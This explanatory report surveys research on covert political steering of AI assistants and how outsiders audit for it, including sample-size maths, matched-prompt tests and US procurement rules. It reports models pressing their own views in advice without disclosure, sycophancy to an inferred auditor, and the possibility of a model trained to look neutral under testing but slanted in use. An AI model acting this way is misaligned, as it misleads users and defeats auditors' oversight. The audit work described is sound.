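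A determined company could also try several things that the main experiment didn't. It could train its model to persuade, which raised a small model's effect by about half in Hackenburg and colleagues' work. The same improvement would raise 0.034 SD only to about 0.05, since better arguments don't give the assistant more opportunities to use them. The company could slant the sources that the assistant retrieves, as the pilot did, or tilt answers to the left or right on every political subject instead of waiting for a single policy to come up. Velez and colleagues reply that a tilt across many topics gives outside auditors more chances to find it, but that doesn't address how persuasive the tilt would be.

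Participants also knew from the consent form that they were in a study and might come across persuasive material. The warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested roughly halved persuasion. If the consent form had done the same, the covert effect would have been about 0.07 SD without it. But a line read weeks earlier is presumably much weaker than a lesson given just before a conversation. The form may also have made participants quicker than ordinary users to notice the assistant's bias.

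Other features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Few people have firm views on the subject, whereas an owner trying to change presidential votes would face stronger opinions. Participants had to keep talking to the assistant to get paid, and the researchers changed the home page when too few people discussed economics. However, 83 percent of the sample had voted in 2024, so it included relatively few of the less engaged people who may be easier to sway. The sample was also about half Democrats and only 16 percent Republicans.

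The paper is dated 25 November 2026, so critics have had little time to respond. Two essays from shortly before it make related arguments. In one, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and that getting people's attention is harder. An assistant's owner, unlike a political campaign, already has people's attention, and participants in the covert group averaged 65 conversations each. The owner's difficulty is that people are paying attention to something other than the owner's message.

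Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that AI now beats expert human persuaders in studies, but nobody has shown it working in the real world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. The field experiment offers one explanation, since the same models that moved people by more than half a standard deviation in a paid conversation barely moved them in ordinary use. The lack of visible effects is also weak evidence that nobody is trying. Even with 2,566 people and random assignment, Velez and colleagues couldn't tell a one-point change in support from zero, so an observer with only election results would have no chance of detecting one.

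## How outsiders can detect a steered assistant

Election results are too noisy to reveal a one-point shift in opinion, but outsiders can check an assistant's answers for steering directly. How much they find depends mostly on how many answers they see. A user sees one answer at a time, on subjects she raised for her own reasons, while an auditor can ask the same assistant thousands of questions, changing one detail at a time, and count how often the answers change.

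### How many answers it takes

Suppose an assistant slips a topic into 3.4 percent of its conversations, the rate at which the covert assistant in the eight-week experiment mentioned basic income. The chance that a user gets through $n$ conversations without seeing it is $0.966^n$. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, she needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.966} \approx 87$$

conversations, or about two months' worth at ten a week.

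This assumes that every conversation is equally likely to contain a mention. Participants in that experiment averaged 65 conversations, so only about 11 percent should have seen no mentions, but 40 percent saw none, partly because the mentions went to people who talked about jobs and money. An auditor can improve her chances by asking about those topics. If the assistant makes a mention in half of those conversations, she has a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one in five conversations.

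Users can see a mention more easily than they can recognise it as steering. A remark about basic income looks normal in an answer about automation, so to recognise the steering, a user would have to notice that such remarks kept coming.

A slant in answers to political questions is harder still to spot. Suppose an assistant used to favour one side in 50 percent of its answers, and after a quiet change it does so in 55 percent. No single answer gives this away, because the old version would have produced plenty just like it. An auditor has to compare the two shares, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the number of answers she needs from each version is

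$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives her an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change (80 percent power).

| Share favouring one side after the change | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 90 |
| 60% | about 385 |
| 55% | about 1,560 |
| 51% | about 39,200 |

A user who asked ten political questions a week would need three years to collect 1,560 answers, and she would need another 1,560 from the old version. An auditor with a script can collect them in an afternoon. But the formula treats the answers as independent, and 1,560 answers to one question about taxes reveal little about how the assistant answers questions about immigration, so the auditor also needs to ask many different questions.

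### Matched prompts for each side

The auditor also has to decide which answers favour a side, which is easier if she compares them in pairs. She chooses two subjects that play similar roles for the left and the right, such as Obama and Reagan, makes the same request about each, and looks for differences in how the assistant responds.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, built 50 such pairs. In one example, GPT-5.5 was asked to criticise Christianity and gave a long list of harms, from colonialism to the cover-up of sexual abuse. When asked to criticise Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack", offered to criticise particular laws and movements, and stressed how varied Muslims are. A reader who saw only one answer might find it reasonable.

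An AI judge read the two answers in each pair together and scored how differently they treated their subjects, using a list of 38 techniques such as adding caveats to only one side or demanding stronger evidence from one side than the other. Phan and colleagues call the resulting score sentiment consistency. A second judge scored how helpful each answer was, because a model could otherwise look balanced by hedging everything.

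| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

One version of Grok had the best average of the two scores among the leading models tested and another had the worst, so an audit of one version is weak evidence about the next.

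The second measure has a misleading name because it averages the helpfulness of individual answers. A model that helps one side fully and refuses the other could score 50 percent, the same as a model that half-helps both. Only a score near 100 percent rules out uneven treatment.

The last row of the table shows an attempt to reduce the bias. For each training topic, Phan and colleagues generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning example answer. A judge then placed the model's answers between the two on a scale from 1 to 5. The training rewarded answers near 3 and multiplied that reward by a helpfulness score, so evasive answers received little reward. About a thousand prompts were enough to lift Qwen3-14B, a small open model, above every leading model they tested. It also rose from 82 to 98 percent on a separate test of even-handedness published by Anthropic. Just telling models to be even-handed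 worked less well. Anthropic's published instructions raised sentiment consistency but lowered helpfulness by about as much.

Phan and colleagues used one company's model as the judge during training and another's to measure the results, which makes it less likely that Qwen only learned to score well with one particular judge. But they define "balanced" as halfway between two invented answers, so if the right-leaning example is milder than the left-leaning one, the halfway point moves left. The topics are also American, and each test is a single question, so the tests would miss a bias that builds up over a long conversation.

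An owner could use the same method to steer an assistant. To tilt it slightly to the right, the owner would only have to reward answers near 4.

### Comparing an assistant with its earlier self

An auditor can avoid defining balance by asking only whether the answers have changed. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe an audit that works as follows:

1. Write a few open questions about a sensitive topic and put each one to the assistant several times.
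2. Ask the same questions again later.
3. Use a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers get similar numbers.
4. Average the numbers for each batch of answers and measure how similar the two averages are.
5. Shuffle the answers to each question between the batches at random, measure the similarity again, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles make the batches look as different as they really were, conclude that the assistant has changed.

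The auditor needs the shuffling to estimate how much two batches would differ by chance, because a model words its answers differently each time.

Kröger and Barkett tried this on four models, changing the system prompt in some comparisons and leaving it alone in others. Overall, the test missed 10 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where nothing had changed. In 186 of the changes, the new prompt told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but never mention it. The test caught 185 of these, even though the questions were about politics in general.

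Those figures are impressive, but a model playing a secret conspiracy theorist has changed far more than one that goes from 50 to 55 percent. Harmless changes, even typing errors in a system prompt, can also set off the test. An auditor who checked ten topics every week would run 520 tests a year and get about 26 false alarms even if the assistant never changed. Real assistants change often, mostly for reasons unrelated to politics.

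An alarm doesn't show which way the answers moved, so somebody still has to read them. An assistant that was already slanted at release would never trigger one. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts, so their results don't show how well the method would detect retraining.

### Advice that passes the standard test

The usual matched-prompt test has an assistant argue for one side and then the other, and checks that it does both equally well. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can pass this test and still press its own opinion on people who ask it for advice.

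They put 220 contested questions to six models. Some concerned public policy, such as whether governments should cancel student debt, and others concerned moral dilemmas, etiquette or software. First they made each model choose a side, to establish its own position. In fresh conversations they then asked it to argue for each side, and also posed as a user who leaned one way and wanted help thinking the question through. Two AI judges scored how far each reply supported either side, up to a maximum of 4. Counting support for the model's own side as positive, Pradhan and colleagues calculated

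$$\text{own influence} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} \qquad \text{user's influence} = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{2}$$

where $s_1$ is the score when the user leans toward the model's side and $s_2$ the score when the user leans against it. A model that agrees completely with everybody gets 4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and the user's is 4. On student debt, Grok 4.6 told users on both sides that governments should not cancel it. It scored 4 both times, so its own influence was 4 and the user's was 0.

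When the researchers asked for arguments, all six models followed the instructions. The user's influence averaged 3.87, and the models' own influence was close to zero. The table shows the results when the user asked for help with the policy questions instead.

| Model | Own influence | User's influence | Replies without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
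| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Grok pushed its own position about five times as hard as the next model, a gap much too large to be due to chance. Three models mostly went along with the user, and two usually declined to reach a conclusion.

The standard test asks a model to argue for a side. It misses steering in the model's advice because the request specifies whose opinion to express. A barrister who can argue either side of a case may still give clients advice that reflects his own politics. An auditor therefore has to ask the model for advice twice, posing as people with opposite political leanings.

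When users leaned against a model's position, the model criticised their view one-sidedly in 46 percent of replies, compared with 16 percent when they leaned toward it. In 85 percent of all these one-sided replies, the model never disclosed that it had a view of its own. That share ranged from 58 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 100 percent for Muse.

That 85 percent figure overstates how secretive the models were. A reply that opens by saying governments should not cancel student debt counts as undisclosed if it doesn't present this as the model's opinion, even though its position is obvious. Claude Sonnet 5's advice on whether a small team should keep its code in one repository or several is a better example of hidden influence. It offered to "pressure-test" the views of two users who disagreed, then nudged both toward a single repository.

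All the scores come from AI judges, whose scores agreed closely but haven't been checked against human ratings. Each kind of request also had only one wording. A bigger problem for detecting steering is that the researchers gave every model the same bare system prompt, so the results don't reflect the instructions a company adds in its own app. In July 2025, xAI's instructions accounted for much of the tilt in the public version of Grok. An auditor who tests only the version sold to developers could miss steering that the owner added through such instructions.

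Because three of the models had publicly available weights, Pradhan and colleagues could also examine their internal activity. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to predict whether the model agreed with the user. Ministral nearly always sided with the user on policy, yet the probe was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for a simple baseline. When the researchers pushed the internal activity in the opposite direction, two of the three models reversed their advice. Outsiders can't run these tests on Grok, ChatGPT or Claude unless the company gives them access.

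### Why a lean does not prove intent

Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training, "deliberately or not". Users' ratings give a good reason not to assume that a lean is deliberate. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Respondents saw OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning and xAI's as the second most, though xAI's owner, Elon Musk, probably didn't want a left-wing chatbot.

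The ratings measure how slanted people think an answer is, which may differ from how slanted it actually is. A correct answer can look slanted to someone who believes something false, and raters may not notice when an answer leaves out an argument they have never heard. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, acknowledges that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct. But the ratings are still useful to a company that wants to be trusted. When the researchers asked models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less biased and better.

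Measuring a lean also requires a baseline, and there is rarely an obvious one. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) used automated browsers to put election questions to four search engines and two chatbots before the 2024 European and American elections. It then counted which parties, politicians and issues came up. A fair assistant might mention every party equally, or in proportion to its last election result, its current polling or its share of news coverage. For a new party that has just surged in the polls, these baselines could give very different answers.

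Damião and colleagues compared their main results with the last three of these baselines and found that the search engines mentioned the far right in Europe more than any of the three would predict. The chatbots were more balanced, but with only 205 chatbot answers, the researchers could have missed fairly large tilts. In the American results, 83 percent of the issues Google brought up mattered more to Republican voters, or 62 percent without the economy.

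Outsiders need other evidence to show intent, such as a hidden instruction, an internal document, or a change that closely follows an owner's complaint. A bias that serves only the owner's interests is more suspicious than a general lean to the left or right, because ordinary training data is less likely to have caused it.

### Assistants that guess who is asking

An audit's results can also depend on who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models on 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. With no information about who was asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the researchers put "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" before the question, the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. Claiming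 to be a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85 and 93 percent.

The models seemed to assume a particular kind of asker even when the prompt didn't identify one. They named a researcher, pollster or academic 94 percent of the time when asked to describe the likely asker. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75 percent of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that an audit with a single prompt partly measures the model's guess about the auditor.

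The Republican sentence may change the answers partly because models misread it as a request to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes. When they introduced the asker as a student, a retiree or an ordinary American, the answers to the 30 most partisan questions changed very little. So the lean auditors find is probably close to what users get if they don't reveal their politics, but it is a poor guide to what a committed Republican gets.

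An auditor should therefore vary who seems to be asking and report the whole range of answers. Otherwise, two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same assistant because they introduced themselves differently. If a model can infer from a multiple-choice format that a researcher is asking, its owner could also train it to be neutral in tests and slanted in conversation, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests.

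Personalised answers cause a similar problem. Many assistants remember earlier conversations, while an auditor usually starts with an empty account. Suppose an owner tilts answers from 50 to 55 percent only for the tenth of users who seem undecided. The average tilt across all users is then half a percentage point. An auditor who samples users at random needs about 157,000 answers from each version to detect it, instead of the 1,560 she would need if the owner tilted answers for everyone. If she guesses which users the owner is targeting and imitates them, 1,560 are enough again. Researchers could also ask real users to donate their conversations, though the people who agree may not be typical.

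Asking the assistant to explain itself doesn't solve the problem either, because a model's stated reasoning can sound complete and still omit something that changed its answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found such influences by changing one detail at a time across many cases and comparing the decisions. Many of the effects were only a few percentage points, so reading a handful of explanations would not have revealed them.

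### What a published prompt can show

Publishing the system prompt saves outsiders some of this work, because a sentence that tells a model to favour someone is easier to spot than its effect on thousands of answers. Anthropic and xAI publish their system prompts. But a prompt doesn't show how the model was trained, and the published copy may be incomplete. xAI's published prompt left out an instruction that the company later blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. Kröger and Barkett couldn't test their method on the prompt behind Grok's answers about South Africa, because xAI never released it.

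Their method could help check whether a published prompt is the one in use. They borrowed it from researchers who wanted to catch people using stolen prompts, a nearly identical problem. An auditor could give the published prompt to the developer version of a model, put the same questions to the public app, and compare the answers. The test is sensitive to small changes in wording, which would help here. The auditor could then ask the company to explain any mismatch, though a mismatch wouldn't prove deception, since the app may also add search results or the date, or use a different version of the model.

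### American rules on political bias

The US government requires some disclosure from companies that sell it AI. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. The White House budget office (OMB) explained how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

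Under the OMB memo, agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as matched prompts on political topics, if they think they need them. A vendor could therefore sell a model to an agency without handing over a measurement of its political bias, although press coverage such as the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* described the memo as an order to measure it. Vendors that refuse to correct violations can lose their contracts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

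*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) mainly criticises the White House memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The memo requires no independent testing, and users' complaints may go only to the vendor. Agencies have to change existing contracts only where "practicable", although most of the big AI companies already had contracts. Hickok also argues that enforcement is uneven, because agencies kept using Grok after a coalition that included her own organisation complained that it was neither objective nor neutral.

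The rules changed again in late September 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, issued a standard contract clause. Contracting officers could use it immediately, although it formally took effect on 19 October. Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and others had objected to parts of an earlier draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version mostly drops that phrase, along with a ban on building in partisan judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias. Where the clause applies, it overrides the vendor's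 own terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

The clause partly addresses Hickok's complaint about testing, because it lets the government run its own automated assessments. The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", which would cover intrusions like Grok's answers about South Africa. That phrase wouldn't cover an assistant that slants its answers only when users ask about politics, though the government may also test for bias in general.

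A government that can punish bias can also decide what counts as bias. The executive order gives "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), which Trump opposes, as its example of an ideological dogma. OMB left the example out when it restated the principle. But *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued contract templates in October in direct support of the order and told its purchasing officials that compliance was mandatory. The GSA clause lets the government assess models for "other factors determined by the Government" and suspend their use at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem.

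A company with large federal contracts could work out, without being told, which answers might put those contracts at risk, and train its model to avoid them. If it sells the same model to everyone, the public would get the altered answers too. None of these articles describes a company doing this, so for now the objection rests on the wording of the rules and the incentives they create.

OMB's list of optional disclosures is also lopsided. Agencies may ask what a vendor changed to comply with foreign governments' regulations, so they could learn that China had required a model to avoid a subject. The list has no matching question about changes made to satisfy the US government.

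There are some safeguards against abuse. The order allows partisan judgments that the user asked for or can readily see, so a company can keep a slant if it is open about it. Matched prompts test both sides the same way, no matter who orders the test. If agencies published the results, outsiders could check whether a model had become more balanced or had only moved toward the administration's views. But the rules require vendors to give their documents to the agency, not to the public.
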